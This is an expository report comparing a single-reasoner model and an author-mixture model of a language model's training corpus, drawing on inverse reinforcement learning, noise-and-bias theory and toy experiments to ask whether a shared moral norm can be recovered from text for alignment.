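# One idealised reasoner or many differing authors: two models of a text corpus

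## Two explanations of why a body of text disagrees with itself

A corpus is a collection of texts. In machine learning, the word usually means the texts a language model learns from, which for a large model include books, news articles, encyclopedias, forum threads and computer code. Millions of people wrote this material, and they contradict one another. One encyclopedia article gives a date that another rules out, and one columnist calls a tax unjust while another calls it overdue.

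There are two broad ways to explain the contradictions. In what this report calls the single-reasoner model, the authors all aim at the same answers but miss them in different ways, because they are careless, tired, misinformed or prejudiced. The corpus is then the damaged output of a single idealised process of reasoning. In the author-mixture model, the authors aim at different answers, so some of them would still disagree even if nobody made a mistake. Which model is right affects what a network can learn from the text, and above all whether the text contains any moral standard that its authors share.

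### Predicting text

Developers build a language model in stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first stage, pre-training, in which a network learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning. A network that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Later training turns it into an assistant and adds preferences the developer chose, so the base model is the better place to look for what the corpus itself supplies.

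The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of one. Formally, as Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines it, a language model is a conditional distribution

p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

that is, a probability for each possible next token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. Pre-training adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that authors actually wrote. Truth comes in only so far as authors wrote true things. If 59 of every 100 documents with a certain opening continue with "yes", the best prediction from that opening alone puts 59% on "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, argues on other grounds, to do with grammar, that "corpus model" would be a better name than "language model". It suits this point too.

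Good prediction takes more than counting words, though. Marks and colleagues give the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Continuing it reliably requires some equivalent of the procedure for long multiplication. Continuing a forum thread requires some model of the people in it, including their goals, which may not appear on the page. Anything like this that helps to produce a text but does not appear in it is a latent variable. Andreas imagines a passage that begins by citing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few authors believe this and it is presumably false, but continuing the passage plausibly requires guessing what else such an author would believe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the same idea to define a persona as the latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's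 documents. Inferring them makes the speaker's next document easier to predict.

### One target or several

The terms "bias" and "noise" come from research on professional judgment. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein picture teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each friend firing one shot. One team's shots cluster well away from the bull's-eye. This is bias, or systematic error, and a sixth shot would probably land in the same wrong place. Noise is unsystematic error, in which shots miss in different directions. Averaging many judgments tends to cancel noise, but not bias that all the judges share.

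In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says that a biased decision may be recognisable on its own, but noise is a statistical property of many judgments and can't be found in a single one. Sibony, speaking to McKinsey Quarterly, defined noise as *unwanted* variability, and added that variability is sometimes harmless and sometimes desirable. His example of noise was two doctors who give one patient different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. Describing the disagreements in a corpus as noise therefore assumes that there is one correct answer all the authors are aiming for. In the author-mixture model, different authors aim for different answers, and each author's own judgments also vary.

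Some disagreements plainly fit the single-target explanation. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 individual facts at random from English Wikipedia and used a search system to look for passages elsewhere in the encyclopedia that contradicted them. The system flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23 of the contradictions. The rate is therefore about 3.3% (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%), though the true figure is probably higher because the system misses some cases. In one example, a French nobleman received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title's creation to 1492, the year of his birth, which looks like a copying error. In a separate collection of 331 contradicted facts, more than half the contradictions were numerical, and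 42% of those were off by exactly one. Semnani and colleagues treat all such contradictions as errors for editors to correct, and contradictory dates are hard to explain any other way.

Andreas describes product reviews, by contrast, as short documents whose authors disagree about basic matters, such as whether a product is any good, though each review is usually coherent. If one buyer wants a light shoe and another wants a shoe that lasts, they may disagree about the same shoe while both reporting their experience accurately. Correcting one review to match the other would make the record worse. The short essay *grown from us* similarly describes a language model as learning a whole "space of voices" from its training text, rather than one person's voice.

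The single-reasoner model nonetheless has a respectable precedent in linguistics. Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, or knowledge of the language, from performance, or what the speaker says on a given occasion. Lapses of attention and memory cause many errors in performance, so, as Veres recounts, Chomsky preferred speakers' judgments about which sentences are acceptable over collections of recorded speech or text. He was looking for an orderly system behind disorderly output, an approach that works to the extent that speakers share the system.

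### Knowledge, standards and values

Whether authors share a target depends a good deal on which of three things they disagree about. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) makes nearly the same three-way distinction, examining what a model treats as real, as knowable and as important.

Authors can differ in what they know. For example, one writer may have seen the charter that created a dukedom, while another has seen only a faulty table. Two people who differ only in what they know will agree once each has the other's information.

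They can also differ in their standards of good reasoning, meaning what they count as evidence and how much of it they require before drawing a conclusion. Suppose two people read the same reports about a herbal remedy, and one gives weight only to controlled trials while the other is impressed by a neighbour's recovery. Exchanging information will not resolve their disagreement, because they have both read the same reports. Comparing their track records might, since a person whose method keeps producing failed predictions has some reason to change it. But that test only persuades people who care about predictive success, and an author who puts scripture or tradition first may not accept it.

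Finally, they can differ in what they value and how much. Two people may agree on every consequence of breaking a promise, and on how to reason from those consequences, but still disagree about whether to break it.

The single-reasoner model is most plausible for knowledge. When the king created the title does not depend on who is writing. The model holds in places for standards of reasoning. Nearly everyone who multiplies 347 by 28 accepts the same procedure and would accept a correction to 9,716, but there is much less agreement about how far to trust an expert or an anecdote. The model is least plausible for values. It requires authors to be approximating a correct answer, so that their disagreements are deviations from it. A philosopher who believes that moral questions have correct answers independent of anyone's opinion may dispute this ranking, but such answers would not support the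 model if most authors were not trying to find them.

Real disputes mix disagreements about facts, evidence and values. People arguing about capital punishment may disagree about whether executions deter murder, which studies of deterrence to trust, and whether a state may kill at all. Moral disagreement in writing is therefore a poor measure of how much people's values differ. It can overstate the difference when each side lacks facts the other has, and understate it when people with quite different values reach the same verdict.

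### Why the choice matters for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, or would want on reflection. It requires some account of what those wants are, and a text corpus might already contain one. A consensus norm is a standard for correct answers or good actions that a corpus's authors share, or would share after correcting their mistakes. If the single-reasoner model were right about morality, all moral writing would express one such norm, with errors. A network that predicted this writing well might contain a representation of the norm, because the norm and a theory of the errors together are a compact way to predict all of it. Developers could then try to find that representation and separate the norm from the errors.

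In an early, related argument, *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) notes that networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal marker for trees, such as one neuron or one direction in their activations. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive networks would develop a similarly simple marker for human values. He thought locating the marker would be the hard part, and gave only about a 10% chance that the whole approach would produce an aligned system in the short term.

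The comparison with trees makes the argument look stronger than it is, since people mostly agree about trees. Wentworth said in a later comment that he was much less confident about values, which vary across cultures far more than the category "tree" does. Another commenter objected that human values, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, are "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things".

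Even if there were a single ideal, a network might not learn it from text. People follow some procedure when they judge whether an object is a tree, and *Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out that training on internet text encourages a network to model that procedure, because it predicts what people write. The training gives no comparable incentive to form an ideal concept of what is "actually" a tree. Similarly, a network could learn very accurately how people make moral judgments, including any bias they share, but correcting that bias would require another source.

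Some researchers still hope that extraction will work. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four base models each label moral claims as true or false, with no human answers to learn from. Their method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On a sample from a large collection of crowdsourced moral judgments, the labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pre-trained networks have latent moral reasoning that this sort of method can bring out.

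The result is evidence that base models encode a good deal of everyday moral opinion, but much weaker evidence that a single standard underlies it. For ETHICS, another of their benchmarks, several people rated each short scenario, and the makers discarded the ambiguous ones, keeping those on which, for example, four of five raters agreed. Both models of the corpus predict success on questions where most people give the same answer. Their predictions differ on contested questions, and filtering for agreement removes many of those.

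If authors differ in values, there may be no consensus norm for a network to represent on the questions that divide them, and so none for any technique to extract. Post-training then looks more like selection. Marks and colleagues describe the base model as able to simulate many characters, and post-training as picking out and refining one of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the further concern that the resulting character may be a patchwork of values inherited from fragments of many speakers. On this view, somebody has to decide which values the finished system should have, because the corpus does not determine them.

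### Two questions and a count of 59%

The rest of this report uses an invented example about the moral principle that a person must keep a promise even when breaking it would do somewhat more good. Many authors answer two yes/no questions that this principle settles. Must Anna repay a loan on the day she promised, although a charity could make better use of the money that week? Must Ben attend a friend's recital as he promised, although he could spend the evening more usefully? Anyone who applies the principle correctly answers "yes" to both, and anyone who rejects it and makes no mistake answers "no" to both. Of all the answers, 59% are "yes".

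The single-reasoner explanation is that "yes" is correct and that each answer independently has a 59% chance of being right. On this view, the authors are all trying to give the correct answer, but they often get it wrong.

On the author-mixture explanation, 60% of the authors hold the principle and 40% reject it. They are careful people, and each gives the answer opposite to their own view only 5% of the time. The "yes" answers then come from holders who answer as they mean to and from rejecters who slip:

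0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59.

The agreement between the two figures is exact, and collecting more answers of the same kind does not disturb it. Suppose *n* different authors answer the question about Anna, one answer each. On either explanation, an author picked at random says "yes" with probability 0.59, so the probability of finding exactly *k* "yes" answers is

C(*n*, *k*) × 0.59ᵏ × 0.41ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

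where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* authors out of *n*. Since the formula is the same for both, no value of *k* favours either. A reader who thought the single-reasoner explanation twice as likely before seeing the count should think it exactly twice as likely after a million answers. The question about Ben, taken alone, gives the same result. A base model that had learned to predict the answers perfectly, with no other clue to who was writing, would put 59% on "yes" in both cases.

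Nor are these the only two candidates. If a share *q* of authors hold the principle and everyone slips at rate *e*, any pair of values with *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = 0.59 fits equally well:

| Share who hold the principle | Rate of slips | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41% | 59% |
| 68% | 25% | 59% |
| 60% | 5% | 59% |
| 59% | 0% | 59% |

The top row is the single-reasoner explanation again if the slips are independent. The bottom row involves no error. The count would fit equally well if "no" were correct and a shared bias made each author say "yes" 59% of the time, so it doesn't even establish that "yes" is the better answer. Distinguishing the single-reasoner explanation from the 60/40 mixture requires knowing how the same author answered both questions.

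## One reasoner whose output is corrupted by noise and bias

In the promise example, the single-reasoner explanation had one correct answer and gave every author a 59% chance of reaching it. A more general version allows answers to be better or worse by degrees. Suppose an ideal process of reasoning assigns a value U*(x, y) to each possible answer y in a context x, where the context might be a question or the opening of a document. Authors don't always pick the answer with the highest value, but they favour better answers over worse ones, choosing y with probability

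p(y | x) = exp(β U*(x, y)) / Σ exp(β U*(x, y′)).

The sum runs over all available answers y′, so the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has no variable for the author, so everyone approximates the same U*, and β ≥ 0 measures how closely.

For Anna's loan, suppose U* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If β is 0, authors answer at random and half of them say "yes". The share saying "yes" is 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, and it approaches 100% as β grows. A share of 59% requires a β of about 0.36, which would make the authors very careless.

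With more than two answers, the formula also predicts which mistakes will be common. Suppose that for 347 × 28 the correct answer, 9,716, has a value of 1, the near miss 9,706 a value of 0.8, and 12 a value of 0. At β = 3, 63% of authors write 9,716, 34% write 9,706 and 3% write 12. Doubling every value and halving β would give the same percentages, so text doesn't determine the values and β separately. This ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't change how the answers rank.

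Noise of this kind always leaves the best answer the most common one. Real errors can do worse, because many people may lean the same way. To allow for this, the model needs a bias term b(x, y), positive for answers that authors overrate and negative for answers they underrate:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(β [U*(x, y) + b(x, y)]),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the ideal answer about Anna's loan is actually "no", with a value of 1 against 0 for "yes", but a strict upbringing has led all the authors to overrate "yes" by 1.36. At β = 1, 59% of them say "yes". Individual authors may have leanings of their own too, but where these point in different directions they act much like noise in a large collection.

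### Where the formula comes from

Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance starts from an idealised speaker. His *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) defined the subject of linguistics as "an ideal speaker-listener, in a completely homogeneous speech-community". This speaker knows the language perfectly and applies that knowledge without "random or characteristic" errors. The random errors correspond to noise and the characteristic errors to bias.

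Chomsky assumed a homogeneous community as a simplification. The assumption does little harm in linguistics, because a linguist who finds two dialects can write a grammar for each. But someone looking for a single moral standard in a corpus who makes the same assumption takes for granted that its authors form one community with one standard, which is the point on which the two models differ.

In Chomsky's terms, the exponential formula is a crude theory of performance. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), researchers usually assume that the probability of a person choosing an action is proportional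 to the exponential of the action's value. They call such agents noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational. Replacing "action" with "answer" gives the first formula above.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use the same rule but argue that noise alone is a poor account of human error. Their example is a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model with only noise may predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong, because it can't represent a mistake that someone makes every day. So Evans and colleagues add false beliefs and a bias towards immediate rewards to the model. In one version, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then changes their mind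 when the thirtieth day arrives.

To test the richer model, they applied it to three short walks in which the same person went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Under a model without the bias, the likely explanation is that the person prefers doughnuts and the café visit was noise. The richer model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the walker took a detour to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. Of 50 human subjects, 54% (±7 points) also thought the person preferred the café. That margin includes an even split, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that the model matches how people reason.

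In another experiment, which bears more directly on a corpus, Evans and colleagues showed people a single walk without telling them what the walker knew or liked. Subjects explained the same walk differently. Some said that he didn't know a nearer doughnut shop was open, others that he preferred the farther one, and others that he had given in to temptation on his way to the café.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

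In the formula with the bias term, the authors' choices depend only on the sum U* + b. Adding any function c(x, y) to U* and subtracting it from b does not change the sum, so it does not change the probability of any answer in any context. Unlimited text by the same authors would therefore show how highly they rate "yes" compared with "no" (up to the choice of scale), but not how much of that rating comes from the ideal and how much from the bias.

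More careful authors would not correct a shared bias. In the version of Anna's case where "no" is the ideal answer, raising β from 1 to 10 raises the share of "yes" answers from 59% to about 97%, so the authors become much more consistent and nearly all of them are wrong. High agreement is evidence of little noise, but it doesn't show whether the authors share a bias. If someone took down the target at the shooting arcade, a visitor could see from the holes in the wall how tightly the shots cluster, but not how far they fell from the bull's-eye.

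ChristianKl's forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* overlooks this difficulty. The post defines the noise at each word of a text as the probability a language model gives to the most likely word at that point, minus the probability it gives to the word the author wrote. ChristianKl argues that a well-trained model can write with less of this noise than the authors it learned from.

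In the promise example, an author who writes "no" has a gap of 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18, and an author who writes "yes" has no gap. If the author-mixture explanation is right, most of the people who wrote "no" reject the principle and said so accurately, and the gap shows only that they are in a minority. The gap can be calculated for any text under either explanation, so finding one is not evidence of a mistake. One commenter on the post suggested that the gap may sometimes be creativity, and another that bias, which the calculation ignores, could be the main factor. ChristianKl conceded in reply that what counts as signal or noise depends partly on perspective.

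The post's main example is a contest at a fair in 1906, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. ChristianKl says that the crowd knew about oxen and so had no bias. The closeness of the two figures does suggest that any shared bias was small, but that evidence came from a weighing scale. If everyone had guessed 200 pounds too high, the guesses would have agreed with one another just as well. (When pooling many noisy answers improves on individual authors is a matter for a later section.)

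### Any goal fits any behaviour

The problem is much broader than a bias term added to U*. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's irrationality. The person's policy π is a complete list of what they would do in each situation. A pair (p, R) explains the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows the whole policy, and ask what the person's goals are.

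Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: for any R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π regardless. Three extreme explanations are especially useful, because they all predict exactly the same behaviour. For an author who always answers "yes" about Anna's loan, they look like this:

| Explanation | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" | How the author chooses |
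|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| No goals | 0 | 0 | Writes "yes" whatever the rewards are |

The formula for noisy authors has the same three readings. Since (−β) × (−U*) = β × U*, reversing both signs leaves every probability unchanged, but the formula then describes authors who reliably prefer worse answers. If U* is zero everywhere, the bias term alone can account for all the text. Requiring β to be positive, as the single-reasoner model does, rules out the anti-rational reading. But this assumes that authors aim at good answers, and the formula fits the text equally well without that assumption.

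Even if authors are not anti-rational, and nobody seriously thinks they are, a goal and its exact opposite can both explain ordinary behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this situation, and calling is sensible under either.

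Inverse reinforcement learning had well-known ambiguities before this result. Some are harmless. For example, doubling all rewards doesn't change what a rational agent does. Others disappear once an observer has seen a rational agent act in enough different environments. The split between goals and errors remains ambiguous however many environments the observer sees, and getting it wrong can lead to large losses. Building on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be without a further assumption.

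### Why the simplest explanation is no help

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when they reject contrived theories that fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A program that produces both a planner and a reward function needs only one more step, running the planner on the rewards, to produce the policy. So no explanation of a person's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. All three explanations in the table are close to that limit, because each adds very little to the policy. The "no goals" explanation adds an instruction to ignore rewards. The rational explanation adds an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, and the anti-rational explanation is the rational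 one with two minus signs added.

A believable account of a person must specify which of their choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would contain many facts like this, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

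This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, because the claim that believable explanations are more complex is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal reasons. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that expresses the believable explanation in a single character. But even if the conjecture is false, a believable explanation with reward R has an almost equally simple counterpart with reward −R and a reversed planner, so simplicity can't be used to tell which is right. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

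### Better prediction, same problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano (2015) reaches a similar conclusion without the theorems. He supposes that a developer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The developer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and thinks it remains wide open.

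He points out that machine learning usually progresses by making models more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person just does what the person does. To do better than the person, a system needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, so the account of people's mistakes is, in his words, "the main affair". He also doubts that a tidy account exists, since human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, but that is not the goal anyone wants to learn from human behaviour.

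In the promise example, a perfect base model is equivalent to Christiano's table. To conclude from its 59% that the ideal reasoner would say "yes", we need an account of the authors' errors, which predicting the next token never provides.

A developer could supply a wrong account. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans (2017) simulate a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. They compare a method that assumes she is rational apart from random noise with one that allows for a bias towards the present. After six days of delay, the noise-only method assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes it on day nine, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the method now attributes the whole sequence to noise. The method that allows for procrastination never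 assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Scoring theories by their predictive accuracy may not expose a mistake like this. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A theory that correctly identifies the goal, but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, could easily do worse. Pre-training also scores networks on prediction, so it is not guaranteed to favour the right theory of an author's aims.

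More varied evidence doesn't always help either. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking makes accurate predictions across a wide range of imaginary situations, but most people who knew about addiction would hesitate to accept it.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a method built for noisily rational agents still ranks all courses of action correctly if its only error is assuming the wrong amount of noise. There is no such guarantee if it makes a wrong assumption about how much the agent discounts the future or what the agent's actions lead to. The proofs only distinguish correct rankings from incorrect ones, so they don't show that a small error about discounting does much harm. They do suggest that, in the model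 of a corpus, an overlooked bias is more worrying than a wrong β, because it can reorder the values, while a wrong β only rescales them.

### What has to come from outside the text

One reply is to assume a known model of error and work backwards. If someone knew b, they could subtract it from the authors' ratings and recover U*. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues do this for agents that plan only part of the way ahead, and can infer an agent's goal even from a plan that fails. Errors can even be useful to an observer who understands them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from its behaviour. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward, and the observer learns where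 that reward is.

But the observer must already know that the agent is over-optimistic. People usually learn about such errors from cases where somebody could check the answers. Teachers know how pupils go wrong in long multiplication because they can do the sums themselves. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, but expects them to fail for designing a city or setting policy. An observer can also learn the error model from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call one attempt at this promising, but it starts from the assumption that people are close to noisily rational.

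Another reply is to ask people which of their answers were mistakes. A corpus already contains many corrections, retractions and apologies, but it contains no reason to believe the apology over the act. The author produced both, and a complete policy includes both. A developer who treats the apology as the better guide is adding a rule, though often a sensible one. Steinhardt and Evans mention the related proposal to rely on choices people make after long thought or expert advice.

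People's judgments of their own mistakes also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. Subjects disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also affect what people say about their own values. In linguistics, Chomsky warned that speakers' reports about their own knowledge of a language may be wrong, yet he used their judgments of sentences as evidence. It seems about right to treat apologies the same way, as fallible evidence, but weighing evidence about mistakes still requires some standard.

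Looking inside the reasoner might avoid some of this. In the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading Alice's procedure. She is playing for money if she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, but playing to lose if she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure stand for, and a corpus doesn't give the observer access to its authors' brains.

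The remaining option is to state explicitly what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such statements normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones, combined with plenty of data, would be enough to determine the rest. They are somewhat encouraged that people often agree about who is being irrational. They argue that neither behaviour nor a preference for simplicity could produce this agreement, so people must already share some assumptions.

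A defender of the single-reasoner model can fairly say that these shared assumptions are a kind of common norm, but it is less certain how far they extend. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Agreement is easiest to find where an independent check exists, as with a sum or the weight of an ox, and the promise principle has no such check. Someone who holds the principle might propose that guilt after breaking a promise marks the act as a mistake, while someone who rejects it might reply that the guilt is the bias, left over from childhood. Every document in the corpus is compatible with either assumption.

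## Many authors with different beliefs, standards and values

The formula for the noisy reasoner has no variable for the author, and the author-mixture model adds one. Let a stand for a type of author, meaning a combination of knowledge, standards and values, and let π(a) be the share of texts that authors of this type write. Then

p(text) = Σ π(a) p(text | a),

where the sum runs over all types and p(text | a) is the probability that an author of type a writes the text. In the promise example, the types are the holders of the principle, with a share of 0.6, and the rejecters, with 0.4.

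The model draws the type once per text, not once per sentence. A columnist who opens by defending a tax rarely attacks it three paragraphs later, so a reader can guess much of the rest from the opening. The model therefore predicts that texts will contradict one another but each will be mostly consistent.

### From beliefs and desires to sentences

Andreas divides the writing of a text into steps, using the belief-desire-intention model of agency associated with the philosopher Michael Bratman:

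1. Draw an agent from the population, with beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D, which rank possible future states. This pair has probability p(B, D).
2. The agent forms an intention I to convey something to readers that will lead them to act as the agent wants. Its probability is p(I | B, D).
3. The agent puts the intention into words, producing the utterance U with probability p(U | I).

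Multiplying the three probabilities and summing over every B, D and I gives p(U), the distribution from which the corpus is sampled. The pair (B, D) serves as the author type a.

For example, two authors can have the same B and a different D. Both believe that a charity would make better use of Anna's money, but one cares more about people keeping their word, and the other cares more about the good the money would do. The first writes "a promise is a promise" to persuade readers that Anna must repay the loan, and the second argues the opposite.

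Knowledge belongs in the agent's beliefs, B, and values in its desires, D. Standards of reasoning have no place of their own, though they could go into the rule by which an agent updates its beliefs after an observation. Andreas suggests telling beliefs from desires by whether they carry information about what the agent has observed. Beliefs do, while desires are independent of it but help to predict what the agent does. This test is hard to apply to a corpus, which seldom records what its authors had seen before they wrote. Beliefs also affect the text only through the author's intention, so an advertiser or a barrister may write fluently in support of something they don't believe.

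### An encyclopedia by three types of author

Andreas invented an incoherent encyclopedia to test whether a network could learn this sort of structure unaided. Its authors come in three equally common types. A-type authors believe one set of simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals", B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists propositions drawn at random from those the author believes.

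Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small language model on them. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, in this case 512 numbers long. The data marked where each article began and ended, but not who wrote it.

Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. This is close to a third each, as in the training data. If A's and B's sets of propositions are the same size and don't overlap, a network that had learned only how common each proposition was would draw all ten propositions from A's set in about one article in a thousand.

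The network's internal state also contained the author's type. A linear classifier given only the state at the fifth token identified the type with 98% accuracy on new articles. If each proposition is one token, that is close to the best possible accuracy. An O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of opening with five propositions from the same set, and then looks just like an A-type or B-type author, which lowers the best possible accuracy by about two percentage points.

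Finally, Andreas started the network from the average of its internal states on A-type articles. It then generated A-type propositions 89% of the time, and the remaining samples were O-type. So although the network as a whole had no coherent view of its toy world, it could imitate an author who did. (Whether large networks do the same with real text is a matter for the next section.)

The experiment is good evidence that learning to predict text can lead a network to track which type of author is writing, at least when the types are few and sharply different. It can't show that real corpora contain such types, because Andreas built them into his corpus. As he points out, real authors don't recite random lists of facts, and their beliefs are too complicated to write down as lists. His three types also differ only in what they believe, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network would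 separate authors by their values or standards of evidence.

It also has no bearing on whether one type of author is right. If everything in A's set were true and the B-type authors had all had the same bad teacher, the 10,000 articles would still be the same, and so would the trained network.

### What counts as an author

The O-type author, who believes contradictions, is an odd person. But if an A-type and a B-type editor wrote an article together, each adding propositions at random, it would look just like O-type work. Real encyclopedia articles usually have several editors. Programs write some texts, genre conventions shape many others, and one person may write in several roles. "Author" is therefore arguably too narrow a name for the hidden variable.

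Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that language models learn varieties of language, meaning populations of texts that share external circumstances, such as twentieth-century Scottish novels by women. Varieties differ by dialect, which depends on the writers' social background, by register, which depends on the setting, and by period. This account is broader than a model of many differing authors, because only dialect concerns authors in the ordinary sense.

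The mixture formula can accommodate all of this, since a can stand for any combination of circumstances that helps to predict a text. But for questions about values it's better to give the situation a variable of its own, s:

p(text) = Σ π(a, s) p(text | a, s).

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses the word "persona" in a similar sense. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because their values stay the same, and the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. Without the situation variable s, a woman who writes obituaries in the morning and restaurant reviews in the evening would look like two authors, because she praises everyone in the obituaries and criticises almost everything in the reviews. Counting roles as authors exaggerates how much people's values differ. Text written by a committee can understate the differences, because the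 agreed wording may hide a disagreement or express a compromise position that no member holds.

The sum should also include text from machines, because a network has to predict it, but a program that issues weather bulletins has no values to compare with a person's. Andreas acknowledges that the belief-desire-intention steps leave out automated text and text that people write for no particular purpose. The types that matter for whether authors share a norm are people, considered across all their roles.

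### Weak and strong heterogeneity

The noisy-reasoner formula from the previous section can be given a separate version for each type of author:

p(y | x, a) ∝ exp(βₐ [Uₐ(x, y) + bₐ(x, y)]).

Each type now has its own β and bias, and Uₐ is the value its authors would assign to each answer if they made no mistakes. Heterogeneity is weak if every type has the same Uₐ, so that authors differ only in their errors and expertise. It is strong if some types would still rank the answers differently after correcting their mistakes, in which case there is no single norm to recover.

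The 40% of authors who reject the promise principle fit either description. They may all have learned ethics from the same confused textbook and would accept the principle once they saw the confusion, or they may understand it perfectly well and still not accept it. Their answers, including the 5% of slips, are the same in both cases. So someone can accept the mixture formula without accepting the author-mixture model, which requires strong heterogeneity.

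Researchers who collect human judgments as training data draw a similar distinction. *Weak perspectivism*, a term from *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), means gathering many people's judgments of each item but settling on one official label. Strong perspectivism means keeping all the judgments. According to Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, weak perspectivism assumes that a correct answer exists and that some people come closer to it than others, which suits a question such as whether a bill passed. Strong perspectivism assumes that several valid answers coexist, which suits judgments of tone or sentiment.

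A researcher who wrongly assumes one correct answer reduces legitimate disagreement to a single number and favours whichever group supplied the most judgments. The opposite mistake, assuming many valid answers when there is only one, may lead the researcher to model noise as a point of view. Sirotkina treats the boundary between differing views and noise as a continuum, since both may contribute to disagreement about a single item.

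Her own study uses about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults to predict which groups will view an image more favourably. She classes disagreement that follows party, race or gender as genuine difference rather than error. That seems right for people's feelings about a photograph of a protest, but the pattern alone doesn't establish it, because a bias shared by members of one party would also produce disagreement along party lines.

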